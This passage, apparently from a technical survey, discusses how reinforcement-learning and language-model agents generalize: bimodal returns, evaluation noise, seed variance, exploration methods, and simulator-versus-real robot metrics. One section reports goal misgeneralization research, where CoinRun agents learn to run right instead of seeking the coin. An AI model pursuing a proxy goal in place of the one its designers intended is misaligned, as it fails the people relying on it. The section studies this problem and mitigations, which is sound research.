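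In the game Space Invaders, Bellemare and colleagues' agent assigned a large probability to a return of 0 for three actions that fired its laser too early and eventually lost the game. Its predictions for the safe actions had no such peak. Bellemare and colleagues argue that treating losing and surviving as separate outcomes, instead of averaging them into a value that never occurs, helps explain why the method plays well. This is modest evidence for two-peaked returns, because the distributions are the agent's predictions rather than measured returns, and many of them were close to a single bell curve.

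In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) measured returns directly. They trained agents on five Atari games with three algorithms, using ten random seeds for each combination, and had each trained agent play 100 games. (The seed determines the network's initial weights and the random choices in training.) On Q\*bert, the scores of single agents trained with A2C had two peaks, and A2C's average of 2,425 was among the least common scores. The other two algorithms did not produce two peaks on Q\*bert, so the game alone was not the cause. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the ten agents' scores, because each agent was fairly consistent but the agents differed from each other.

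### Two policies with the same average

Suppose a steady policy earns 500 in nearly every episode and a risky policy earns 0 or 1,000 equally often. Each falls when a random disturbance exceeds its safety margin, measured in standard deviations of the disturbance. The risky policy has a margin of 0, so it stays up with probability $\Phi(0) = 50\%$. The steady policy has a margin of 3, so it almost never falls.

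A small shift that cuts both margins by 0.25 lowers the risky policy's success rate to $\Phi(-0.25) = 40\%$ and its return to about 400, while the steady policy loses less than one point. A headwind that lowers the return by 100 points for any robot that stays up hurts the steady policy more, leaving it at 400 and the risky policy at 450. The two policies have the same horizontal position on the return plot, but which one is higher depends on the type of shift.

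Language-model agents show a similar contrast across tasks. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of attempts and Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, but Astra solved 46.9% of the tasks on all 20 attempts, compared with only 17.6% for Kimi-K3. About 80% of Astra's successes therefore came from tasks it always solved, compared with about 30% of Kimi-K3's. The margin model predicts that if a shift reduced the margin on every task equally, Kimi-K3 would lose more, because success rates near 50% fall fastest. Li and colleagues did not test this prediction.

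### Clusters at the floor and the ceiling

Returns can also cluster near the minimum and maximum, when some agents master a task and others never learn it. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 agents per task with PPO. On pendulum-swingup, which requires swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs failed. On 26 of the 48 tasks from the DeepMind suite, even the 95th-percentile run earned less than 200 of a possible 1,000.

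Suppose half the agents score about 10% in both familiar and new conditions and the other half about 90%. Within each half, scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, and an agent's ID score carries no information about its OOD score. The Pearson correlation, which is the ordinary correlation whose square is the R² of a fitted line, is the variance that the two axes share divided by the total variance on each. Each half lies 40 points from the overall average, so

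$$r = \frac{40^2}{40^2 + 5^2} = 0.985,$$

and R² is 0.97. If only one agent in ten belongs to the upper group, R² is still 0.92. Rank correlation is harder to fool, but with two equal groups it comes to 0.75.

Part of this effect appears in the results of Li and colleagues. Across the 14 models that they did not train further, the correlation between success on auto-insurance tasks and on booking tasks is 0.95. Among the seven models that solved more than 45% of the insurance tasks it is 0.15, and among the seven that solved fewer than 30% it is 0.97. Measurement error and the narrower range of scores account for some of the drop in the upper group. Even so, someone choosing among the seven best models by insurance score would learn little about how well they handle bookings.

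### How noise hides a perfect relation

Sampling noise has the opposite effect and can make a perfect relation look weak. If an agent has true success rate $p$ and is tested over $n$ episodes, its measured success rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At $p = 50\%$, that is 7.1 points for an agent tested over 50 episodes and 0.5 points for a classifier tested on 10,000 images.

Suppose the agents' true ID and OOD rates lie exactly on a rising line, and on both axes they have a standard deviation of $\sigma = 10$ points across agents. The tester sees each true rate plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma_e = 7.1$ points, treating every agent as if its rate were near 50%. The errors on the two axes are independent of each other and of the true rates, so they add nothing to the covariance, which stays at $\sigma^2 = 100$. They do add to the variance on each axis, which rises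 from 100 to 150. The expected correlation is therefore about

$$r = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \sigma_e^2} = \frac{100}{150} = 0.67, \qquad R^2 = 0.44.$$

R² would rise to 0.79 with 200 episodes per agent in each setting and to 0.91 with 500. Reaching 0.95 would take about 960 episodes. With 10,000 test images, the same spread of scores would give an R² of 0.995.

These are typical values for a large number of agents. With only ten agents and 50 episodes each, the measured R² could easily be anywhere from near 0 to about 0.8. Noise on the horizontal axis also lowers the slope of the fitted line, in this case from 1 to 0.67. A shallow slope in a small study is therefore weak evidence about how much strong agents lose.

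### Repeated runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this noise for language-model agents. They ran 12 configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, for 60,000 task attempts in total. The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied at temperature zero, the setting at which a model picks tokens least randomly.

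One of the agents, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If it had the same 34.4% chance on every task, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. Its runs varied less because it solved some tasks consistently and others rarely. Over five attempts, it would solve 15.5% of the tasks every time and fail 47.1% every time.

A tester who wants to know how an agent would do on other tasks of the same kind has a second source of error, the choice of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the two. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the variance of the average score is

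$$\frac{1}{M}\left(v + \frac{w}{N}\right),$$

where $v$ is the variance of the true success rate between tasks and $w$ is the average of $p(1-p)$ over tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 2.5 points, which is far too optimistic. Even unlimited runs on those 20 tasks would leave about 7.

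This error affects the return plot less if every agent takes the same tasks, because an unusually hard set moves all the dots in the same direction. The remaining error comes from tasks that are hard for one agent and easy for another.

Agents also differ in how noisy they are. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), several agents attempted 50 tasks repeatedly. Results varied on 18% of the tasks for the steadiest agent and 46% for the least steady, so the same number of episodes can give quite different precision for different agents. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), failures on one of three task types kept recurring, and 11 of 13 agents failed every task of that type at least once in three attempts. Running those agents more often would measure the weakness more precisely but would not remove it.

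### Variation between training seeds

Two agents trained the same way except for the random seed can end up with very different returns. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to control a simulated running robot with TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, and varied only the seed. They split the agents into two groups of five and found a statistically significant difference between the groups' average learning curves. They tested one algorithm on one robot, so the result does not establish how often such differences occur.

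Agarwal and colleagues used a much larger sample, training five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with two to three hours of play per game. Papers on this benchmark had mostly used three to five runs. The median score remained quite uncertain even with 50 runs, and two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could differ by as much as 20%.

Tanaka and Mahmood compared how much scores vary between runs for agents and classifiers. In their image-classification experiments, the middle 90% of 100 runs never spanned more than 5% of the score range. For agents, across 21 tasks on which all the algorithms made some progress, the average span was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, which also learns to predict the environment. Design and data therefore determine a classifier's accuracy much more closely than they do an agent's return.

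The effect of seed variation on the return plot depends on what each dot represents. If a dot is one trained agent tested in both settings, seed variation spreads the dots out, but it lowers R² only if the seeds that raise returns in one setting don't raise them in the other. If a dot is an algorithm whose ID and OOD scores come from different training runs, seed variation acts like sampling noise on both axes. This noise shrinks with more training runs, not more test episodes.

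### Small changes to a policy

One more training step can sharply change an agent's return. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, took 600 policies saved while PPO, SAC and another algorithm, TD3, learned to control a simulated robot. They applied 1,000 different single training updates to each policy and ran each updated policy. For some of the original policies, up to about 10% of the updates cut the return to less than half its typical value.

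The simulator and the policies were deterministic, so rerunning an updated policy from the same start would give the same return. In a simulated two-legged walker, the failing policy moved just like a successful one until a sudden misstep ended the episode. Policies with similar average returns differed widely in how often an update made them fail. For a one-legged hopping robot, Rahn and colleagues compared an unstable gait that was sometimes faster with a stable upright one. These gaits resemble the risky and steady policies, except that the network changes instead of the environment.

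They suggest that the same fragility may cause trouble when a robot moves from simulation to reality. If so, two agents with equal ID returns would lose different amounts under a small shift. The evidence for this link is indirect, because a changed weight and a changed floor disturb the robot in different ways.

Similar swings occur in imitation learning. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise* (2023), the return jumped up and down between successive training steps while the imitation loss moved by less than 1% of its range. Because the loss is an open-loop score, it could not be used to identify the steps that produced a policy that controlled the simulated robot badly. The size of the problem also depends on the training method. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) reports that policies trained with evolution strategies, which learn by trying random changes to the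 network, could tolerate changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO's policies before losing a task they had solved.

### Scatter that more episodes would remove

The noise calculation extends to agents whose true scores do not lie exactly on a line. Let the reliability of a score be the share of its variance across agents that comes from true differences. Then, roughly,

$$R^2_{\text{measured}} = R^2_{\text{true}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{ID}} \times \text{reliability}_{\text{OOD}}.$$

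A tester can estimate each reliability by running every agent twice in the same setting and correlating the two sets of scores.

If the true R² is 0.75 and the true rates again have a standard deviation of 10 points, 50 episodes per agent give a measured R² of about 0.33. With 1,000 episodes per agent it rises to 0.71, and with more it approaches 0.75. If a study with 1,000 episodes per agent found 0.33, the true R² would be about 0.35.

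The remaining 0.25 in this example comes from differences in how agents respond to the shift, for instance because they visit different states, recover differently or have different safety margins. Some of it can also come from which checkpoint the tester saved, since the next one might fall where this one stays up. Testing several neighboring checkpoints would average out that part.

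## How exploration during training changes generalization

Some of the differences in how agents respond to a shift come from training. Most classifiers on the line learned from the same photographs, and pretrained models, which had also learned from other data, sometimes did not fall on it. An agent trained by reinforcement, or trial and error with rewards, has no fixed data set. It learns from the states its own actions lead to, so two agents in the same training environment can learn from different data.

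Exploration means trying actions other than the one the agent currently rates highest. An agent that explores little soon finds one good route and sees the same states thousands of times, while one that explores more also learns about states that add nothing to its training return but may matter in new conditions.

### Families of related environments

Researchers describe a family of related environments as a contextual Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and rules under which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The contextual version adds a *context*, which stays fixed during an episode and can change between episodes. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) gives as examples the random seed that generates a game level and the simulated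 house in which a robot has to find an object. The agent's score is its average return over contexts.

A tester can measure an agent's score on the training contexts, on fresh contexts from the same source, or on contexts from a different source. A classifier's ID accuracy is measured on photographs it did not train on, so an agent's ID score should come from fresh contexts from the same source. Many reinforcement-learning papers use the score on the training contexts instead. If they used fresh contexts, some of the losses they report in new environments would already appear as a lower ID score on the horizontal axis of a return plot.

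### A grid where knowing the best route is not enough

*On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu, 2023) isolates the effect of exploration with a 5 × 5 grid. In training, the agent starts in one corner and must reach an adjacent corner, four moves away. Reaching it earns 2 points and ends the episode, and every other move loses 0.04 points, so the best possible return is 1.88. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, so the best route takes eight moves and earns 1.72.

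The agents used Q-learning. They kept a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that would follow action $a$ in state $s$, and updated that entry each time they tried the action in that state. They used no neural network, which could have given poor estimates for unfamiliar squares, so any mistake came from a lack of experience.

Jiang and colleagues compared two ways of exploring. An ε-greedy agent takes a random action with probability ε and its highest-rated action otherwise. An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) agent always takes the action with the highest value of

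$$Q(s,a) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(s,a)}},$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far, $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it has tried the action in that state, and $c$ sets the strength of the bonus. The bonus is large for actions the agent has seldom tried, so the agent keeps going back to neglected parts of the grid.

Jiang and colleagues trained UCB and ε-greedy agents 100 times each, for 1,000 episodes per run. Both kinds quickly reached the best return from the training corner. From the new corner, the UCB agents reliably found the best route, while the ε-greedy agents did much worse on average and varied widely from run to run. Taking more random actions did not close the gap, as the ε-greedy agents were still far behind at 0.9, the best ε tested.

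The trained agents act deterministically, so an agent that gets lost in this grid goes in circles until the 250-step limit and earns −10. On a plot of test return against training return, agents with the same training return of 1.88 could therefore have a test return of about 1.72 or −10.

Q-learning theory offers a possible explanation. The number of steps an agent needs to estimate the value of every state-action combination accurately is inversely proportional to how often it tries the rarest one. The grid has about 100 combinations, so an agent that explored evenly would spend about 1% of its steps on each. If a randomly wandering agent spent only 0.1% of its steps on the rarest one, it would need ten times as many steps.

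A second experiment changed the rules of movement instead of the starting point. The agents learned to cross a 7 × 7 grid in calm conditions. In the test, wind blew them two squares off course with 40% probability. UCB agents again did better than ε-greedy ones, because exploring during training had taught them what to do in the squares where the wind left them.

In both grids, the agent could have visited the test states during training. *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that the reasoning of Jiang and colleagues applies mainly to such reachable states. In a house with a new floor plan, many states would be unreachable in training. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) argues that exploration can help there too, because practice in a wider range of states works like extra training data.

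### Exploring where value estimates are uncertain

Counting visits doesn't work in a video game, where an agent may never see exactly the same screen twice. Jiang and colleagues instead developed EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble), which explores where the agent is uncertain about value. Its neural network has five output heads, each trained on different samples of the agent's experience. Each head predicts the whole distribution of the return after an action, as 200 quantiles.

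A return can be uncertain because the agent lacks experience or because the outcome really varies, for example between levels that look alike. More data reduces only the uncertainty that comes from inexperience. EDE estimates that part by calculating the variance of the heads' predictions for each quantile and averaging over the quantiles to get $\sigma^2_{\text{epi}}$. The agent then takes the action with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + \varphi\,\sigma_{\text{epi}}(s,a)$, where $\varphi$ sets how strongly it explores. If all five heads predict an average return of 5 for one action, but 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 for another, the agent takes the second action because the averages are equal and the predictions for the second vary more.

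Jiang and colleagues tested EDE on Procgen, a collection of 16 video games with computer-generated levels. Agents trained on 200 levels of a game, then played the full range. EDE's median test score was almost three times that of QR-DQN, the method it builds on. Its interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was more than twice QR-DQN's. Exploring according to total uncertainty, which includes real variation in outcomes, did significantly worse.

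The Procgen gain mixes two effects, because better exploration can raise the training score as well as improve generalization. An agent that improves equally on old and new levels moves along a line instead of leaving it. The grid is cleaner evidence because the training returns there were equal.

In Crafter, a survival game, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the method it modified. Exploration may not account for the whole gain, because Jiang and colleagues also changed how the agent represents returns, how much data it uses per update and how it selects that data. Crafter generates a new world for every episode in both training and testing, so the result reflects learning across many worlds, not transfer to a different kind of world.

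The best way to explore also depends on how many contexts the agent trains in. Henaff and colleagues rewarded agents for visiting new positions in a maze of rooms with lava walls. One bonus rewarded positions the agent had rarely visited in all of its training, and the other rewarded positions it had not yet visited in the current episode. With a single map, the agents' average rewards were 0.99 with the whole-training bonus and 0.83 with the per-episode one. With ten maps, they were 0.02 and 0.78. The whole-training bonus fails because a visit to the top-left corner of one map makes the same corner of every other map count as familiar, although its contents differ. Henaff and colleagues trained new agents for each number of maps, so the experiment did not test transfer, but it does show that the ranking of two exploration methods in one environment can reverse in a family of environments.

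### Uncertainty about which environment the agent is in

Exploration cannot remove all uncertainty when an agent trains in only a few environments. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in a new zoo. It can look through the window of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos, it can learn to read every map perfectly, so ordinary training leads it to rely on the map. If it reads only 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows would have worked 15 percentage points more often.

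The map contains all the information the robot needs, but the robot's training doesn't determine how to read every new map. Ghosh and colleagues treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. Here the hidden part is which of the possible environments the agent is in. They call it an *epistemic* POMDP because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

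Let $D$ be the training evidence and $P(M\mid D)$ the probability that environment $M$ is the real one, given that evidence. If the probabilities are right, the expected return of a policy in the test is its average return over all the environments that fit the evidence,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{test}}(\pi)\right] = \sum_M P(M\mid D)\,R_M(\pi).$$

The policy with the highest average performance across environments may not be the best one in any single environment. In every zoo, going straight to the otters is better than looking through windows to find them, but looking can still be the best choice for a robot that isn't sure where they are.

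The best policy may also need memory or randomness. Ghosh and colleagues had an agent guess the category of a clothing picture until it was right, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. After standard training, an agent that guessed wrong on a new picture repeated the same guess, because its first guess had always been right in training.

Suppose the agent is 80% sure that a picture shows a shirt and 20% sure that it shows a coat. If it always guesses "shirt" and the episode lasts at most 100 steps, it loses an average of 20 points. If it can't remember its earlier guesses, its best policy is to choose at random, in proportion to the square roots of the two probabilities. It then guesses "shirt" two thirds of the time and loses 0.8 points on average. If it guesses "shirt" first and remembers to switch to "coat" when that is wrong, it loses only 0.2 points on average. All three agents could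 score perfectly on the training pictures, where they are certain of the answer.

The right amount of randomness depends on how uncertain the agent is, so adding the same amount everywhere does not solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues therefore trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalized them for disagreeing. The combined policy still gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favors. It scored higher than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. When PPO trained on only 50 levels of the Maze game, its score on new levels fell during training and ended below that of the random policy it started from.

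This argument applies even without a distribution shift, because the new zoos or levels come from the same source as the training ones. A tester who uses fresh zoos for the ID axis would already see that the map reader is worse. But two robots with equal scores on fresh zoos can still score differently after a shift. If the maps in the next group of zoos are drawn in a different style, a map reader's success rate falls, while a robot that looks through windows still finds the otters 95% of the time.

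### Agents that pursue different goals

New environments from the same source don't help an agent learn the intended goal if they all reward two different goals equally. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a Procgen game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies to collect a coin. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the right-hand end. Then they moved the coin to random places.

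The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new environment but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In training, getting the coin and going right earned exactly the same return.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested an agent on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple policy that only moved or jumped to the right. They suggest that the trained agent got slightly more coins because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The score alone is misleading, since an agent that tried to reach the coin but often died on the way could also succeed in 59% of levels.

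Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Judging by the success rate of Armstrong and colleagues' simple policy, an agent that always runs right would miss the coin in roughly 45% of those levels. It would lose only about 1% of its training return compared with an agent that seeks the coin, but after the shift their success rates could differ by up to 45 percentage points. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the training coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

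Langosco and colleagues also ran experiments that separated a goal's color from its shape and its location from its reward. They trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then tested them with a yellow gem and a red line. The agents went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. In another game, agents used keys to open chests, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When test levels had more keys than chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys, although they needed only half of them.

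The training objective also affects which goal an agent learns. Most methods maximize the average return over training levels. An alternative is to minimize the largest *regret*, the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can occur under the average-return objective, even when training nearly maximizes it, but not under the regret objective. In experiments on generated grids, regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the policy that minimizes the largest regret.

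These failures resemble those of a classifier that identifies cows by the grass. But they don't necessarily scatter the points on a plot of performance in familiar and new conditions. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior across several training seeds, so agents trained in the same way would probably cluster together. The large vertical gap separates agents trained with different coin positions.

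### Language-model agents trained by reinforcement

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to further train two sizes of the open language model Qwen2.5. They trained each size separately in five text-based environments: an online shop, questions that require a search engine, household tasks, a crafting game and a grid world called BabyAI. They then tested all ten resulting agents in all five environments. In the environment where an agent had trained, scores rose by an average of 51 points for the smaller model and 41 for the larger. In the other environments, they rose by only 3.3 and 3.4 points.

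Agents with the same base model and algorithm generalized very differently depending on where they trained. The larger model scored 28.6% in the online shop before this training, 47.1% after training on search questions, and 10.3% after training in BabyAI. Xi and colleagues attribute the drop to the agent learning to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI provides at every step. Across the ten agents, the gain in the training environment explains only about 6% of the variation in the average gain elsewhere. That comparison is rough, because a point may be harder to gain in one environment than in another.

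The order of training also affected generalization. Agents that trained in BabyAI and then on search questions scored 15.6 points higher than agents that trained in the opposite order when tested in the crafting game, which neither group had trained on.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one of four environments at a time, and its success often fell in the other three. To test whether agents lose more elsewhere the more they specialize, they doubled the training time in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, which raised the agent's gain there from 36 to 68 points. That agent still did better in the other environments than agents trained in the online shop or on household tasks, whose gains in their own environments were no larger.

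Adding irrelevant details to the text the agent reads, such as the color of a wall, also made the training data more varied. Agents trained in the online shop gained 28.7 points there without these details and 27.7 with them, but the details raised their success on household tasks from 17.0% to 25.8%. This change is almost vertical on a plot of performance in new environments against performance in familiar ones.

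Training that directly encourages exploration also seems to help. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that agents rewarded only for completing tasks settle too early on familiar patterns and learn little about their environment. Rewarding them for how much of the environment they discover improved their robustness and later task performance.

In *State2State* (2026), random exploration produced better training tasks than exploration by a strong language model, which tended to visit the kinds of states that human-written tasks involve. Training on tasks built from states visited during exploration also transferred better from simulated science experiments to household tasks than training on human-written tasks.

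Some gains in new environments may accompany gains in familiar ones. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) trained agents to predict the results of their actions as well as to complete tasks. Adding the prediction training raised success from 66.7% to 76.3% in unseen household environments, and from 70.0% to 77.9% in the paper's main comparison on household tasks. These gains are similar, so the agents may have moved along a line relating performance in familiar and new environments.

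### Whether each family of agents has its own line

Each agent collects its own training data, but agents that share an algorithm and a training budget might collect similar data. Their scores could then fall on one line, as those of classifiers trained on the same photographs do. This is especially plausible for language-model agents with the same base model. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) argues that reinforcement training of these agents mostly refines behavior the base model already produces, so what they explore depends heavily on that model.

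Some results from Procgen support this view. Jiang and colleagues compared seven PPO-based algorithms and found that, in many games, the relation between scores on training levels and new levels was almost a straight line with a slope of 1. Most of the outliers came from PLR, which picks training levels in a way that lowers the agent's training score. The other six algorithms sample levels evenly, and for them the relation has an R² of 0.99 in the game Plunder.

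In the game Climber, the R² for the same six algorithms is about zero. Two of them, PPG and IDAAC, both scored 10.2 on the training levels, but PPG scored 2.8 on new levels and IDAAC scored 8.3. Without PPG, the R² would be 0.79. Each game has only six data points, and the horizontal axis shows scores on training levels, so part of PPG's drop would probably appear in a proper in-distribution score.

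Agents that share an algorithm don't necessarily collect similar data either. The ε-greedy agents in the grid had the same algorithm, budget and environment, and differed only in their random choices, yet their test returns varied widely. Lan and colleagues' humanoid agents are another example, as each learned its own posture.

A plot that mixes agents with different exploration methods or training environments should therefore show scatter that more test episodes would not remove. The evidence that each training method has its own line is weaker, because none of these studies trained enough agents of varying skill with each method to fit one. Separate lines are most likely when the training data determine what the agents learn, as the few randomly placed coins did in CoinRun. They are least likely when the states an agent learns about depend on chance, as they did for the ε-greedy agents,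 because even agents trained with the same method would then scatter.

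## Robots and simulated controllers in new environments

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment by Miller and colleagues with robots or simulated controllers. This would involve training hundreds of policies with different algorithms and networks, scoring each one in familiar and new conditions, and fitting a single line on rescaled axes. Robotics researchers have run large experiments with closed-loop scores on both axes, but for other purposes, such as choosing an image encoder or checking whether a simulator can stand in for a real robot.

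### A robot finger and 11,520 policies

*The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) came closest in scale. The study used a simulated three-jointed robot finger that could touch or push a cube in a bowl-shaped arena. In each policy, a pretrained encoder network compressed the camera image into ten numbers, and a control network used those numbers and the angles and speeds of the joints to choose how to move.

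They trained 240 encoders on simulated images of cubes in eight colors and froze them. They then trained the control networks with reinforcement learning, using the SAC algorithm, on cubes in only four of those colors. For the reaching task, in which the finger has to touch the cube, they trained 20 control networks on each encoder, or 4,800 policies. Pushing the cube to a goal takes longer to learn, so they trained only ten control networks on each of 96 encoders, or 960 policies. They repeated both sets with a penalty on the weights in the control network's first layer, for a total of 11,520 policies.

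The first of the seven test environments was the training environment. The second had cubes in the four remaining colors, which were new to the control network but not to the encoder, and the third had cubes in colors new to both. The next three used the same three sets of colors with a sphere instead of a cube, and the last was the real robot.

On both tasks, policies with higher training return also tended to have higher test return when the colors were new only to the control network. When the colors were new to the encoder as well, training return no longer predicted test return.

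The encoder's errors could explain this. Suppose two encoders both locate a red cube to within 2 millimeters, so the policies built on them do equally well in training. If one encoder misplaces a purple cube by 1 centimeter and the other by 8, the policies will do very differently on purple cubes. Training returns can't predict this difference, so it appears as scatter on the return plot.

A ceiling on the training scores could also hide a relation, because all the reaching policies scored almost perfectly in the training environment, leaving little variation to predict from. But the ceiling is probably not the whole explanation. The same narrow range of training returns did predict returns when only the control network faced new colors. Pushing scores also varied more, and the pattern was the same.

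The policies were also much more alike than the classifiers on the line. They shared an algorithm, network size and training time, and the main sweep included no deliberately weak policies. Träuble and colleagues saved each policy at four points during training and tested those versions in three of the environments. The data for a plot running from poor to good policies therefore exist, but the team used the data to study how encoders affect learning speed and did not fit a line.

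Policies trained with the weight penalty did not share a line with those trained without it. The penalty generally raised scores on new colors and lowered training return, slightly for reaching and significantly for pushing. On a plot of both groups, the penalized policies would be further left and higher up. Irrelevant details in the training text shifted language-model agents in a similar way.

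### Predicting test return from the encoder's errors

Träuble and colleagues found a predictor of how policies perform in new environments that takes less computing to obtain than training return. They trained a small network to predict facts about the scene, such as the cube's position, from the ten numbers an encoder outputs, then measured its error on images with the same kind of shift that the policies would face. Learning to reach takes about 1,000 times as much computing as this prediction task.

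For reaching with colors new to the encoder, the rank correlation between the prediction score and the policies' return was 0.80 without the weight penalty and 0.89 with it. Prediction accuracy on familiar images did not help predict return, with rank correlations of −0.17 and −0.11. Most of the useful signal came from predictions of the cube's position and rotation, which the control network could not get from any other input.

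This prediction test is an open-loop score, and open-loop scores were often poor guides to driving. It may work better here because a reaching episode lasts only two seconds and the cube does not move, so errors have little time to build up. But the correlations were also strong for pushing, where the cube does move. Unlike steering error on ordinary recordings, the test also measures the part of the policy that the shift affects most.

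Träuble and colleagues then ran 960 of the reaching policies on the real robot without further training, testing each on a red cube in two positions. Policies that did better in simulation on colors new to the encoder also tended to do better on the real robot. Red was a training color, but real photographs look quite different from the simulated images, so both tests gave the encoder images unlike those it was trained on.

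The measured correlation probably understates the true one, because each policy had about two real episodes. But the 960 policies used only 96 encoders, so they provide much less evidence about encoders than 960 separate encoders would. In a harder test, Träuble and colleagues selected 50 policies whose encoders had predicted well on real images and gave them green and blue cubes. About 80% of the policies brought the finger within 5 centimeters of the cube on average.

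### Changing the robot's body

A shift can also change the robot itself. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Internal Models Is Correlated with Reward* (2021) describes tests on simulated robots whose limbs had new lengths and masses, as an animal's might after an injury or during growth. The researchers trained policies with rewards, and they trained separate models without rewards on the transitions from one state and action to the next. The models' performance on the changed bodies correlated with how much reward the policies lost.

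This result relates two effects of the same shift, but it does not show whether the policies with the highest return on the original body also did best on the changed ones.

Clark and colleagues found no such correlation for their environment models, but those models had to predict recordings from unfamiliar demonstrators. The policies did not face that change in their final test. The two results are compatible if a prediction score helps only when the model and the policy face the same change.

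Returns are also harder to compare when agents' bodies change. *DMAP* (2022) tested agents on bodies with limb lengths and thicknesses far outside the training range. Some could not walk and collected more penalties than reward, so their returns were negative. Because some bodies allow higher returns than others, the researchers divided each agent's return by that of a reference agent, the Oracle, on the same body. Without that step, a tester who pooled results from many bodies could mistake the effect of an awkward body for a poor policy.

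### How researchers judge a simulator

Many robotics researchers want to replace some trials on real robots with simulated ones, and they check a simulator by testing the same policies in both. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for this purpose. Their policies had learned from recordings of real robots, so the real laboratory was the familiar environment and the simulator was the new one. Träuble and colleagues had gone from simulation to real robots.

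The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, r, between real and simulated success rates. It penalizes curved relationships, and Li, Hsu and colleagues point out that small amounts of noise can change it drastically when the policies perform alike. Rank correlation handles curves, but it penalizes swapping two nearly equal policies as much as swapping a good one and a bad one.

They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$ and $S_i$ its simulated one. If reality and the simulator disagree about which of two policies is better, the violation is the gap between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. The MMRV takes the worst violation for each of the $N$ policies and averages them:

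$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 when the two orders disagree and 0 when they agree, so a perfect simulator has an MMRV of 0.

One of their tasks, putting a carrot on a plate, shows how this works with three policies.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1-X | 0% | 4.2% |
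| Octo-Base | 25.0% | 8.3% |
| Octo-Small | 8.3% | 9.7% |

The simulator correctly ranks RT-1-X last but swaps the two Octo policies, whose real success rates differ by 16.7 percentage points. The worst violation is 0 for RT-1-X and 0.167 for each Octo policy, which average to an MMRV of 0.111. The Pearson correlation is 0.575 and the rank correlation is 0.5. If the Octo policies' real success rates had differed by only 2 points, the rank correlation would still be 0.5, but the MMRV would fall to 0.013.

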